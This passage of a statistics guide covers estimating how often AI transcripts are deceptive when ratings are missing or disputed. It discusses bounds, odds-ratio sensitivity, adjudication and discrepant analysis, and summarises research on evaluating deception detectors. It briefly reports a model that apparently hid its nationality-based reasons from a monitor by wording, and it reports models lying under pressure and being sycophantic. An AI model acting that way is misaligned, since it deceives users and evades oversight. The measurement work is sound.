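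Bounds are quite narrow when few values are missing. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested language models that recommend housing, and 3.1% of the calls to the models returned unusable output. The failure rate varied with the identity suggested in the prompt, so the researchers calculated bounds instead of relying on the usable outputs alone. One observed rate of 39.0% had bounds of 37.8% and 41.0%. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which measures how well language models predict people's answers, allowed each missing prediction to be anything from perfect to as bad as possible. Of the 117 comparisons that had shown a clear difference, 15 no longer did.

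### Narrowing the bounds

An assumption can narrow the bounds without reducing them to a single number. If the developer assumes that unrated transcripts are at least as likely to be deceptive as rated ones, the lower bound rises from 12.5% to 15.6%. If the assumption holds among transcripts of the same length, the lower bound is 17.5%. Also assuming that at most half of the unrated transcripts are deceptive lowers the upper bound to 22.5%.

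Each added assumption makes the result more precise but gives critics something else to dispute. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". An assumption can also seem modest and be wrong. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examined a Norwegian survey about work during the Covid-19 lockdown. Official records supplied the true averages for everyone, including people who had not taken part. The worst-case bounds were wide, and some narrower ranges missed the true averages badly even though their assumptions had seemed weak.

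Comparing groups can narrow the bounds too. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records bound their patients' chance of survival to 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups have the same chance of survival, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 50% and 60%. A developer who assigns transcripts at random to several teams of raters can do the same if the teams apply the same standard.

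### The odds-ratio adjustment

The developer can also choose a number for how much the unrated transcripts differ from the rated ones, and see what follows. The usual choice is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of "yes" among unrated items by the odds among rated items with the same features. Zhang and colleagues give the formula

rate among unrated = (OR × odds) / (1 + OR × odds)

where OR is the chosen odds ratio and "odds" means the odds of "yes" among the rated items.

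For the long transcripts, the odds are 69/171, or 0.404. An odds ratio of 2 doubles this to 0.807, which corresponds to a rate of 44.7%, so about 71 of the 160 unrated long transcripts would be deceptive. The same calculation gives 18.2% for short transcripts, or about 7 of 40. Adding these to the 125 known cases gives an overall rate of 20.4%.

| Odds ratio | Deceptive among the 200 unrated | Overall rate |
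|---|---|---|
| 0 (all "no") | 0 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 15.4% |
| 1 (missing at random, given length) | 50 | 17.5% |
| 2 | 79 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 98 | 22.3% |
| 5 | 121 | 24.6% |
| Infinite (all "yes") | 200 | 32.5% |

Odds ratios are symmetrical, so a ratio of 2 also means that the odds of going unrated are twice as high for a deceptive transcript as for an honest one of the same length. Some people may find this version easier to judge.

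A tipping-point analysis starts with a conclusion and finds the assumption that would overturn it. Suppose the developer wants to claim that fewer than one in five of the 1,000 transcripts are deceptive. The claim fails if 75 of the unrated transcripts are deceptive, because that brings the total to 200. This corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.84. The developer and critics can then debate whether a ratio that high is plausible, which it probably is if raters often abandon a transcript when they suspect a lie.

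This tipping point applies only to these 1,000 transcripts. If they are a sample from a larger set, the estimate also has sampling error. The confidence interval from multiple imputation reached 20.5% at a ratio of 1, so the developer could not confidently make the claim about the larger set even if ratings were missing at random.

### One smoking trial under many assumptions

Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *A general method for handling missing binary outcome data*, show how much such assumptions can matter when researchers compare two groups. Their model has a separate odds ratio for each combination of treatment group and earlier smoking status:

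log odds of smoking if missing = log odds of smoking if observed + β

where β is the logarithm of the odds ratio. If every β is zero, the outcomes are missing at random. If every β is infinitely large, all missing participants are smokers, as the Russell Standard requires. Last observation carried forward needs a β of minus infinity for people who were not smoking earlier and plus infinity for people who were. The familiar methods are therefore special cases of one model, and analysts can choose values in between.

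They illustrate the calculation with the group in the iQuit trial that received tailored advice. Of the participants who counted as non-smokers at the start, 63% of those with a known outcome were smoking at the end. With β = 1, an odds ratio of about 2.7, the estimate for those with a missing outcome is 82%. Among participants who were smoking at the start, the figures are 80% and 92%. The estimated smoking rate for the whole group is then 85%, compared with 77% among those whose outcomes were known.

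The researchers also reanalysed a trial of 489 people that tested adding group sessions to a stop-smoking programme. Outcomes were missing for 18% of the treatment group and 28% of the control group. The table below shows the odds ratio for smoking between the two groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A value below 1 favours the treatment. This is different from the odds ratio chosen for missing outcomes, which compares missing with observed participants. The extreme version applies each assumption to everyone with a missing outcome, and the moderate version only doubles or halves their odds of smoking in the same direction.

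| Missing in treatment group | Missing in control group | Extreme version | Moderate version |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0.72 (0.44–1.18) | – |
| Smoking | Smoking | 0.62 (0.38–1.01) | 0.68 (0.41–1.11) |
| Same as before | Same as before | 0.68 (0.44–1.03) | 0.69 (0.43–1.12) |
| At random | Same as before | 0.81 (0.51–1.28) | 0.72 (0.44–1.17) |
| At random | Smoking | 0.48 (0.29–0.78) | 0.61 (0.37–1.01) |
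| Same as before | At random | 0.60 (0.38–0.95) | 0.69 (0.42–1.13) |
| Same as before | Smoking | 0.40 (0.25–0.63) | 0.59 (0.36–0.97) |
| Smoking | At random | 0.93 (0.57–1.52) | 0.79 (0.48–1.30) |
| Smoking | Same as before | 1.05 (0.67–1.65) | 0.79 (0.49–1.29) |

Under the extreme assumptions, the estimates range from a large benefit (0.40) to a slight harm (1.05), while under the moderate ones they stay between 0.59 and 0.79. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the results are not very sensitive to the missing data. That is fair for the direction of the effect, though the effect is statistically significant in one of the eight moderate scenarios and not in the other seven.

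The results change most when the two groups are given different assumptions. When both groups get the same assumption, even the extreme results stay between 0.62 and 0.72. A developer comparing two models should therefore vary the odds ratio separately for each, especially if raters skip the two models' transcripts for different reasons.

Each confidence interval is calculated as if the chosen β were correct. It leaves out the uncertainty about β, so readers have to look at the whole range of plausible rows. When data are missing at two stages, the analyst needs an odds ratio for each stage. In the trial of college smokers, Zhang and colleagues tried ratios of 1 to 5 and infinity for both the missing surveys and the missing urine samples, and the estimated treatment effects depended on the choice.

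### Choosing a plausible range

An analyst can make almost any conclusion look fragile or robust by widening or narrowing the range of odds ratios. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise setting the range before analysing the data, if possible. Otherwise, a developer who already knows that the tipping point is 1.84 may be tempted to decide that anything above 1.5 is unrealistic.

Leurent and colleagues discuss the likely reasons for missing data with a trial's investigators in advance, including reasons that might differ between treatment groups. They then report the result under each assumption and indicate how plausible that assumption is. A reader who disagrees with the investigators can at least find the result under an assumption they consider more believable.

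Experts can probably estimate percentages more easily than odds ratios. The developer could tell experienced raters that about 29 in 100 rated long transcripts were deceptive, and ask how many of 100 unrated ones they would expect to be deceptive. If they answered 35 to 55, the odds ratio would be between about 1.3 and 3.0. Applying this range to transcripts of both lengths gives an overall rate of 18.6% to 22.3%. The tipping point lies inside the experts' range, so the developer should not claim that fewer than one in five transcripts are deceptive.

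Experts can all be wrong in the same direction, so a follow-up sample is better evidence. In the hypothetical sample above, 20 of 50 unrated transcripts were deceptive, giving an odds ratio of about 2.1. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the deception rate among unrated transcripts is about 28% to 54%, which puts the odds ratio between about 1.1 and 3.7. This range is no narrower than the experts' range, but a larger follow-up sample would narrow it.

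### Selection models

Selection models try to estimate the effect of the rating on missingness instead of assuming it. The economist James Heckman introduced the standard version in the 1970s. It has two equations, one for whether an item gets a rating and one for what the rating is:

rated if aX + cZ + u > 0

"yes" if bX + e > 0

X stands for the recorded features, and u and e stand for everything unrecorded. If u and e are unrelated, ratings are missing at random given X. If they are negatively correlated, items with a hidden tendency towards "yes" are less likely to be rated. Z is the selection variable. It must affect whether an item is rated but have no other connection with its rating.

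A randomly assigned reminder is a good example of Z. Suppose a developer randomly splits 2,000 transcripts into two groups of 1,000 and sends raters a reminder for only one group.

| | Rated | "Yes" | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 700 | 84 | 12% |
| Reminder | 900 | 144 | 16% |
| Difference | 200 | 60 | 30% |

Because the groups were assigned at random, their true rates should be about the same, so the gap between 12% and 16% is evidence that missingness depends on the rating. The reminder brought in about 200 extra ratings, of which about 60 were "yes". If the 100 transcripts still unrated in the reminder group are like those 200, the rate in that group is (144 + 30)/1,000, or 17.4%. A selection model makes a similar extrapolation, using an assumed distribution for u and e.

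HIV surveys show how much difference this can make. People who suspect that they are infected may refuse a test, so missing results probably depend on the result. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) analyses a survey in rural South Africa in which only 45% of women agreed to a test. Of those tested, 27% were HIV positive. Imputation from recorded features raised the estimate only to 28%. Selection models gave estimates from 33% to 39%, depending on the assumed distribution and the selection variables, which were the interviewer's identity and a food voucher that interviewers gave out in the last ten weeks of the survey. The worst-case bounds, with an allowance for sampling error, ran from 12% to 68%. For men, some confidence intervals were too wide to show whether there was any bias.

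The corrections vary a lot between surveys. Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, confirmed an earlier finding that the model sharply raised the estimate for Zambian men, from 12.3% to 20.1% in their analysis. For Zimbabwean men, the estimate rose only from 14.8% to 15.1%. In Lesotho, the correction was larger in a later survey with fewer missing tests, but it deserves less trust because the researchers had trouble getting the model to converge.

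Without a valid selection variable, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution of u and e, which nobody can check for the unrated items. Estimating the effect of quitting on response in iQuit without using the contact attempts failed for much the same reason. Slocum, Johnston and Bushway (2007) warn criminologists in *Is the Magic Still There?* that Heckman's method "is not a magic solution" and that researchers must first understand where the bias comes from.

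A variable can look suitable and still break the rule. Interviewer identity is a reasonable choice in HIV surveys because an interviewer can affect whether someone agrees to a blood test but not the test's result. Rater identity would be a poor choice for transcripts because the rater decides both whether to answer and what to answer. Workload has a similar problem, even if a developer randomly assigns longer queues to some raters. Tired raters may miss lies as well as skip transcripts, and the model would count the missed lies as evidence of selective skipping.

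The selection variable must also strongly affect whether people respond. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a survey that randomised its title, an advance postcard and other features. These had no clear effect on response, so the researchers used records of repeated contact attempts instead. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), randomly assigned incentives and reminders more than doubled the response rate, but only from 1.9% to about 4.5%. Any correction would still have to extrapolate to the other 95% of people invited.

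Even strong, randomly assigned incentives can give misleading results if people fail to respond for different reasons. In the Norwegian survey, higher payments brought in more people but made the participants less like the nonparticipants. Dutz and colleagues found evidence that some nonparticipants saw the invitation and declined, while others never saw it. The two groups differed from participants in work and earnings, but in opposite directions. A model that used payments and the timing of reminders to account for both groups came closer to the truth than existing methods. A rating platform should likewise distinguish raters who open a transcript and give up from those who never open it. Higher pay may persuade the first group, while a reminder is more likely to reach the second.

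### Using an AI judge's ratings of the unrated items

An AI judge can provide information about the items people left unrated. The first section's two datasets of 1,000 items had the same human ratings, including 120 "yes", but 80 of the 160 blanks were real cases in one dataset and about 23 in the other. Suppose an AI judge rates all the items in each dataset, and among those with human ratings it flags 70% of the "yes" items and 10% of the "no" items. If its true and false positive rates are the same on the blanks, it will flag 64 of them in the first dataset and about 30 in the second.

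The developer can then estimate how many of the blanks are real cases. If the judge flags 64 of the 160 blanks, or 40%, and m is the share of all the blanks that are real cases, then 0.7m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.4. This gives m = 0.5, so 80 of the blanks are real cases and the overall rate is the correct 20%.

Statisticians call a measurement used in this way a shadow variable. It must be related to the true rating but, given that rating and the recorded features, independent of whether a person rated the item. The second condition could easily fail for subtle lies, which raters may skip and the judge may miss. If the judge flagged only half of the hidden cases, it would flag 48 blanks, and the same calculation would give 53 hidden cases instead of 80. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses AI measurements to narrow the bounds and adds a sensitivity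 parameter for how far the second condition fails. The bounds can only widen as the parameter grows.

### Feedback that users volunteer

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of an AI system are very sparse and probably missing not at random. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat assistant for software developers, users rated about 0.6% of the turns, so the worst-case bounds on satisfaction would be more than 99 percentage points wide.

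Suppose that 10,000 conversations produce 200 thumbs-up and 300 thumbs-down, that users are either satisfied or dissatisfied, and that they click honestly. If k is how many times as likely a dissatisfied user is to click as a satisfied one, then

odds of satisfaction = k × (thumbs-up / thumbs-down)

If satisfied and dissatisfied users click equally often, 40% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click, the share is 67%, and if they are five times as likely, it is 77%. The counts fit all three cases equally well. Morandi and Viswanathan describe this as two equations with three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the click rate of each group.

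In their simulations, rough assumptions about click rates usually brought the estimate much closer to the truth, though the 95% interval in the main simulation still ran from 38% to 72%. A model that ignored the difference in click rates within topics fitted the observed feedback almost as well, but its estimate was 26 points too low. Wrong assumptions could also make the estimate worse. In a simulation where both kinds of user clicked equally often within each topic, the adjusted estimate was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the raw average.

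Their calculation shows that k is hard to estimate from the feedback alone. If between 30% and 70% of users are satisfied, a ratio of two thumbs-down to every thumbs-up is consistent with any k from 0.9 to 4.7.

Some researchers rely on trends in user feedback instead of its level. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate very good and very bad conversations, so rates in rated conversations should not be compared with rates in general traffic. It still treats trends over time as informative, which is reasonable only if users' clicking habits stay the same. Suppose two thirds of users are satisfied throughout, but a new button design raises k, how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate as satisfied users, from 3 to 4. The share of thumbs-up will then fall from 40% to 33%.

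An operator can learn more by asking a random sample of users for a rating and making an effort to get answers. With 300 answers and no refusals, the margin of error on the satisfaction rate would be less than six percentage points. If some users refused, the bounds would widen only by the share who did.

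## Settling disputes by majority vote, discussion or expert decision

Most of the calculations so far have treated the majority vote as correct. In the running example, 150 of the 800 rated transcripts had a split vote, and a two-to-one vote is weak evidence for a label. To get a better label, the developer can collect more votes, ask the raters to discuss the transcript or consult someone with more expertise. Which of these helps depends on why the raters disagreed.

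### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements come from slips, as when a tired rater misses a sentence or clicks the wrong button. Others come from missing context. When a model says it has run the tests, for example, one rater may see only its final message while another checks the claim against the log. The criteria may also be vague, so that one rater counts leaving out an awkward fact as deception and another counts only false statements. Or the raters may have different values and so disagree about, say, whether it is deceptive to praise a bad poem.

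A further judgement usually resolves disagreements caused by slips. It resolves those caused by missing context only if the new judge sees more than the original raters did. Where the criteria are vague, the adjudicator is inventing the missing rule, so the developer should write that rule down and apply it to all the transcripts, including those on which the raters agreed. A further judgement can't resolve differences in values, because the adjudicator's verdict is one more opinion.

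Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Any disagreement about how often a name appears in a document is an error, but disagreement about whether a remark is sexist is worth keeping because people draw on their own experience and beliefs to decide. People also make mistakes in subjective tasks, so Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study in which someone examines each disagreement to find its cause.

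They also warn against using ever more detailed rules to force agreement. In a study they recount, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by violence and concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders agreed, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime drama full of fights.

### Majority votes and tie-breaks

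Majority voting relies on raters being right more often than not and making their mistakes independently. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) gives the example of assessors who each wrongly report an event in 10% of patients who did not have one. A majority of three assessors is wrong in 2.8% of these patients if their mistakes are independent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but in 10% if they always make the same mistakes.

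Kahan and colleagues simulated trials in which each assessor misjudged 20% of outcomes. Using three assessors instead of one raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between assessors was 0.10, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when it was 0.90. Going from five assessors to seven added less than four percentage points, and they concluded that using more than three generally has little benefit.

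Majority voting lowers accuracy when most raters are wrong about a certain kind of item. If each rater independently notices a subtle lie only 40% of the time, a majority of three raters will notice it 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time.

To save money, many teams use two raters and call in a third only to break ties. If the third rater works to the same standard and does not know how the others voted, this gives the same labels as a majority of three. In the running example, the first two raters would have disagreed on about 100 of the 150 split transcripts, so the developer would have needed about 1,700 ratings for the 800 transcripts instead of 2,400. But the other 50 would have looked unanimous, because the third rater, who disagreed, would not have rated them.

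### Discussion

Discussion works well when one person has noticed something the others missed, such as a line in the log that contradicts the model's report, but badly when the group follows its most confident member. Suppose three raters each err on 20% of transcripts. If they vote independently, the majority will be wrong on 10.4%. If discussion lowers each rater's error rate to 15% but they then always agree with one dominant colleague, the group will be wrong on 15%. Kahan and colleagues therefore advise choosing between independent and group decisions by which is likely to produce fewer errors. Raters can at least record their own verdicts before they talk, so that it is clear how often discussion changed them.

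### A senior adjudicator

Letting an expert settle disputes assumes that the expert makes fewer mistakes than the raters. Suppose a specialist reviews the 150 split transcripts and finds deception in 50 of the 60 with two "yes" votes and 30 of the 90 with one. Adding the 65 transcripts that all three raters marked "yes" gives 145 of 800, or 18.1%, compared with 15.6% by majority vote. But the specialist hasn't reviewed the 650 unanimous transcripts, so any deceptive transcript that all three raters missed is still labelled honest.

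A more serious mistake is to send the specialist only the transcripts that someone has already labelled deceptive. Kahan and colleagues describe the same practice in trials, where a central expert often re-examines only the events that a local doctor reports. The final label is "yes" only if both say "yes", which removes false alarms but adds the expert's missed cases to the doctor's. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and that one rater flags 80% of these and 5% of the honest ones. The rater flags 160 deceptive transcripts and 40 honest ones, so the errors cancel and the estimated rate is the correct 20%. A specialist who errs on only 2% of transcripts then reviews those 200 and confirms about 158. The estimate falls to 15.8%, even though the specialist is more accurate than the rater.

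Kahan and colleagues point out that this practice is contradictory, since it relies on the local doctor to rule events out but not to identify them. They suggest passing on every case the doctor can't definitely rule out. In the running example, that would mean sending the specialist at least the 215 transcripts with one or more "yes" votes, instead of the 125 with a majority. For situations where nobody knows whether local or central assessors are more accurate, they found that a majority vote among one local and two central assessors did well across a range of conditions.

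### Whether adjudication changes the results of trials

Clinical trials provide evidence on whether this work changes conclusions. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* describes the usual arrangement. Local investigators assess each outcome and send scans, notes or video to a central team of experts, whose verdict normally replaces the local one in the analysis.

A study's conclusion often stays the same whichever reviewers' ratings are used. In a trial of a drug for stomach and oesophageal cancer, *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports that central reviewers disagreed with local reviewers on 8 of 147 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.39 by local review and 0.40 by central review. A large stroke trial gave a similar result, reported in *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not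 affect trial's safety results*.

Differences are more likely when local doctors know who got which treatment. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* compared the two kinds of review in such trials and found a slight difference in the time until the disease progressed, but none in the share of patients whose tumours responded. Only about half of the reports that mentioned both kinds of review gave results from both, so the comparison may have missed larger differences.

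A small difference can still matter when a result is close to the significance threshold. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that verdicts from central committees and reports from local investigators mostly gave similar treatment effects, with the PARAGON-HF trial as an exception. In that trial, the committee's verdicts on hospital admissions for heart failure gave a borderline result, while the investigators' reports and a second expert review with less strict criteria both gave nominally positive results. Committees can reject real events because the paperwork is incomplete, so stricter judgement is not always more accurate.

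These findings are only partly reassuring for AI research. When assessors make errors at the same rates in both groups, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. With rates of 95% and 5%, a true difference of 20 percentage points is measured as 18, which would rarely change a conclusion. A developer comparing two models can expect the same small effect if the raters do not know which model wrote each transcript and are equally accurate on both. But an estimate of a single model's deception rate can be badly wrong. If 2% of transcripts are deceptive, the same error rates give an estimate of 6.8%.

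### Expert panels

Some conditions, such as dementia and heart failure, have no single test that settles the diagnosis. Researchers who need a reference standard for them often ask a panel of experts to diagnose each patient from everything known about them. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies that did this. Of the 63 that gave the size of the panel, 29 had only two members and 18 had three. Bertens and colleagues thought these panels small, given that researchers use panels because the diagnosis is difficult.

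The studies were also hard to reproduce. Only 29 of the 81 reported how the panel handled disagreements, and the methods ranged from voting to consulting another expert. One study counted the disease as absent when the panel could not agree. Many reported a "consensus diagnosis" without explaining how the panel reached it. Only 17 reported a measure of how consistent the experts were, although a panel can easily check this by judging some patients twice without seeing its earlier verdicts.

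Some studies have used better procedures. In *A Novel Host-Proteome Signature for Distinguishing between Acute Bacterial and Viral Infections*, three doctors diagnosed each patient without seeing one another's answers or the result of the new test, and they could answer "indeterminate". Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018) argue in *Dichotomization of the reference standard* that forcing an unsure panel to say yes or no can bias the measured accuracy of a test. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, two panels divided the patients between them, but both assessed 20 of the patients to measure how far the panels agreed.

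Letting junior raters handle most items saves money on experts. In *Classifying the diagnosis of study participants in clinical trials*, medical students and junior doctors agreed with a specialist panel on 50 of 60 patients. That may be good enough for a first pass, but if a detector is tested against the junior labels, the ten disagreements could raise or lower its score by many points.

### Incorporation bias

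Incorporation bias can affect an adjudicator who sees the output of the detector under test, just as it can affect reviewers who see an AI judge's answers. Suppose a detector is right on 105 of the 150 split transcripts, or 70%. A specialist who cannot see its output is right on 120, and the two make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 93 transcripts (84 where both are right and 9 where both are wrong) and disagree on 57. If the specialist instead sees the detector's answers and adopts them on a third of those 57, the two will agree on 112 transcripts, and the detector's measured accuracy will rise from 62% to about 75% even though its answers are the same.

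| On the 150 split transcripts | Specialist cannot see the output | Specialist sees the output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 120 | 115 |
| Labels that match the detector | 93 | 112 |
| Detector's measured accuracy | 62% | 75% |
| Detector's true accuracy | 70% | 70% |

The labels have become slightly worse, but the detector's score has risen by 13 percentage points. In the extreme case, a developer uses an AI judge's verdicts as the reference standard, so the judge scores 100% by definition.

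Hiding the detector's output also means hiding anything that reveals it, such as highlighted passages or a queue sorted by suspicion. Bertens and colleagues note, however, that an expert who lacks a useful piece of evidence may make more mistakes. In two of the studies they reviewed, the panel therefore gave one verdict before seeing the test result and another after. A developer can do the same, using the first verdict to score the detector and comparing the two to see how much the detector influenced the specialist.

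### Discrepant analysis

Bias can also come from the choice of items to re-examine, even if the adjudicator sees no output and makes no mistakes. In the 1990s, researchers compared new DNA-based tests for chlamydia with older methods that missed some infections. When the two disagreed, the researchers used a further test to decide which was right, and corrected the reference standard accordingly. They did not recheck results on which the two agreed. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, showed that rechecking only the disagreements exaggerates the new test's accuracy, even when the further test is perfect.

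Re-examining a disagreement between the detector and the label can only raise the detector's score or leave it unchanged. If the label was wrong, correcting it turns the detector's apparent error into a success. If the label was right, nothing changes. Corrections would lower the score only where the detector and the label are both wrong, and nobody re-examines those cases because the two agree.

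Suppose 80 of 800 labels are wrong, and a perfect adjudicator re-examines every transcript on which a detector and the label disagree. The last of the three detectors in the table shares many of the raters' mistakes. It is wrong on 60 of the 80 mislabelled transcripts and 60 of the other 720.

| Detector | True accuracy | Agreement with original labels | After correcting disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|
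| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the raters' | 90% | 82% | 91% |
| Misses many of the same lies as the raters | 85% | 90% | 92.5% |

A coin toss appears to beat chance. In the middle row, the corrected score is closer to the truth than the original, which may explain why the method has had defenders. But the developer cannot tell from the disagreements alone whether the detector belongs in the middle row or the last one, where the correction increases an existing error. *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 2001) rejects the defence and argues on principle that a new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease.

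Researchers still use the method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* re-tested 62 results on which the new test and the comparison methods disagreed, and reports that positive agreement then "improved" to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles the problem better, because it reports the findings from investigating disagreements but does not use those findings in the performance figures.

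The same temptation exists in AI research. The honesty benchmark MASK checks whether a model contradicts one specific fact. In one scenario, a church's AI assistant admitted that there were rodents in the building, so MASK labelled it honest. But the assistant also invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was dealing with them, and an automatic rater called this deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that its researchers often agreed with the automatic rater when they inspected such cases. That is a good reason to question the labels, but correcting those cases alone could only raise the automatic rater's score.

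The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes a sound alternative, which is to re-examine all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and to adjust the estimates for the sampling. In the last row of the table, the detector and the labels agree on 720 transcripts. A random quarter of these (180) should contain about 15 on which both are wrong. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 60 such errors among the 720. The detector's estimated accuracy is then (20 + 720 − 60)/800 = 85%, which is correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 88%.

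A developer who asks for a second opinion on the detector's mistakes is doing discrepant analysis. Sending split votes to a specialist is different, because the raters' votes, not the detector's output, determine which transcripts the specialist sees.

### A second pass over the labels of lies

A second judgement can change many of a dataset's labels. For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of language models. They asked a model a question neutrally and took the answer as its belief, then asked again under pressure, for instance by telling it to protect a client's reputation. They treated an answer that contradicted the first as a candidate lie. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the correct answers, and about 25% of the labels changed.

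The changes mattered most for sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user against its own stated belief, and self-sycophancy, where it judges a message differently if the message appears to be its own. For self-sycophancy, the researchers report 46% label instability. Measured lie rates for both behaviours differed considerably between the original labels and GPT-5's, but less for other kinds of lie. The original method counted every change of answer towards the user's view as sycophancy, although models sometimes change their answers at random. If a model moves towards the user's view in 12% of cases and away from it in another 12%, that method gives a sycophancy rate of 12% even though there may be no sycophancy.

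GPT-5's labels are probably better, but the published evidence is limited. One person labelled 65 examples in seven categories, and GPT-5 agreed on 53 of them. It agreed on all ten examples of sycophancy but only six of the ten involving games. The sycophancy result is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 69%. The comparison contained no examples of self-sycophancy, the category with the least stable labels. A majority vote among five AI judges did not help, matching the person on 51 examples. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

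The labels also limit what the detector scores can show. Detectors that the researchers trained on some kinds of lie reached an AUC of 0.95 on those kinds but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. One explanation they offer is that many of the labelled lies were not lies, so the detectors learned to recognise agreement with the user instead. They also tested language models that had not been trained as detectors, and one of the prompts defined lying in much the same way as GPT-5's instructions. A high score with that prompt may partly show that two language models interpret the same definitions in the same way.

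### When a transcript cannot settle the question

Adjudication assumes that a careful enough judge could find the right answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubt this for strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Labelling behaviour as strategic deception makes a claim about what the model believed and wanted, and they identify three reasons why researchers can seldom be confident of such a claim.

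Deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then only wants to play may be trying to fool its owner, or may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. To find out, someone would have to see how it behaves when the owner is plainly sceptical. The same uncertainty arose when researchers trained a model to assess loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It could have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it could have picked up a habit of wording.

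Role-play is another difficulty. When a MASK prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret service agent concealing a security breach from the president, it replied with a false assurance and described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. The DeepMind researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince it otherwise. But when they gave it a persona from MASK and then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. A model that contradicts an earlier answer may therefore be lying in one context and sincere in another. Adding more experts would not resolve this, because the transcript they read doesn't contain the evidence they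 need.

Some researchers, including Hopkins and colleagues, avoid the question of intent by looking for statements that the model believes to be false. This is easier because consistent answers to neutral questions are reasonable evidence of a belief, though role-play and changing beliefs still make this harder to judge. Others rely on the model's written reasoning. A stated plan to deceive is clear evidence, but labelling everything else as honest would miss any deception that the model does not write down.

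Smith, Chughtai and Nanda do not think these difficulties are insurmountable. Researchers can change one feature of a scenario at a time and see whether the model still deceives when it has nothing to gain. They can also study agents that act as well as talk, because actions may contradict what a model says it believes. Another proposal requires no labels for individual items. Two equally good players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. But the game needs careful design, because a detector could succeed by learning which roles have a reason to lie.

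For the split transcripts in the running example, the developer could ask the specialist whether the model said something that its log contradicts, which someone with access to the log can usually answer. To label a transcript as strategic deception, the developer would need to rerun the scenario with different incentives. Where that is impossible, "cannot tell" is more accurate than a label chosen by casting vote.

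## Estimating the truth from raters' error rates

A developer who can't settle every disputed transcript can still estimate how many are deceptive if they know how often the raters make mistakes. The idea comes from medical screening. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explains how to correct it.

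### Correcting a rate for known errors

Positive results include both real cases and false alarms, so

observed rate = true rate × true positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose again that each rater independently flags 80% of deceptive transcripts and 5% of honest ones. A majority of three raters then flags 89.6% of the deceptive ones (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³) and 0.7% of the honest ones (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). In the running example, the majority flagged 15.6% of the 800 rated transcripts, so the corrected rate is (0.156 − 0.007)/(0.896 − 0.007), or 16.8%. On these assumptions, the majority missed about 14 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flagged about 5 honest ones. The correction adjusts the total but doesn't show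 which transcripts have the wrong label.

The correction for raters' errors can also follow a correction for missing ratings. Weighting by length gave a rate of 17.5% for all 1,000 transcripts, and correcting that figure for raters' errors gives 18.9%. This is valid only if raters are equally accurate on short and long transcripts. Otherwise, the analyst needs separate error rates for each group, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

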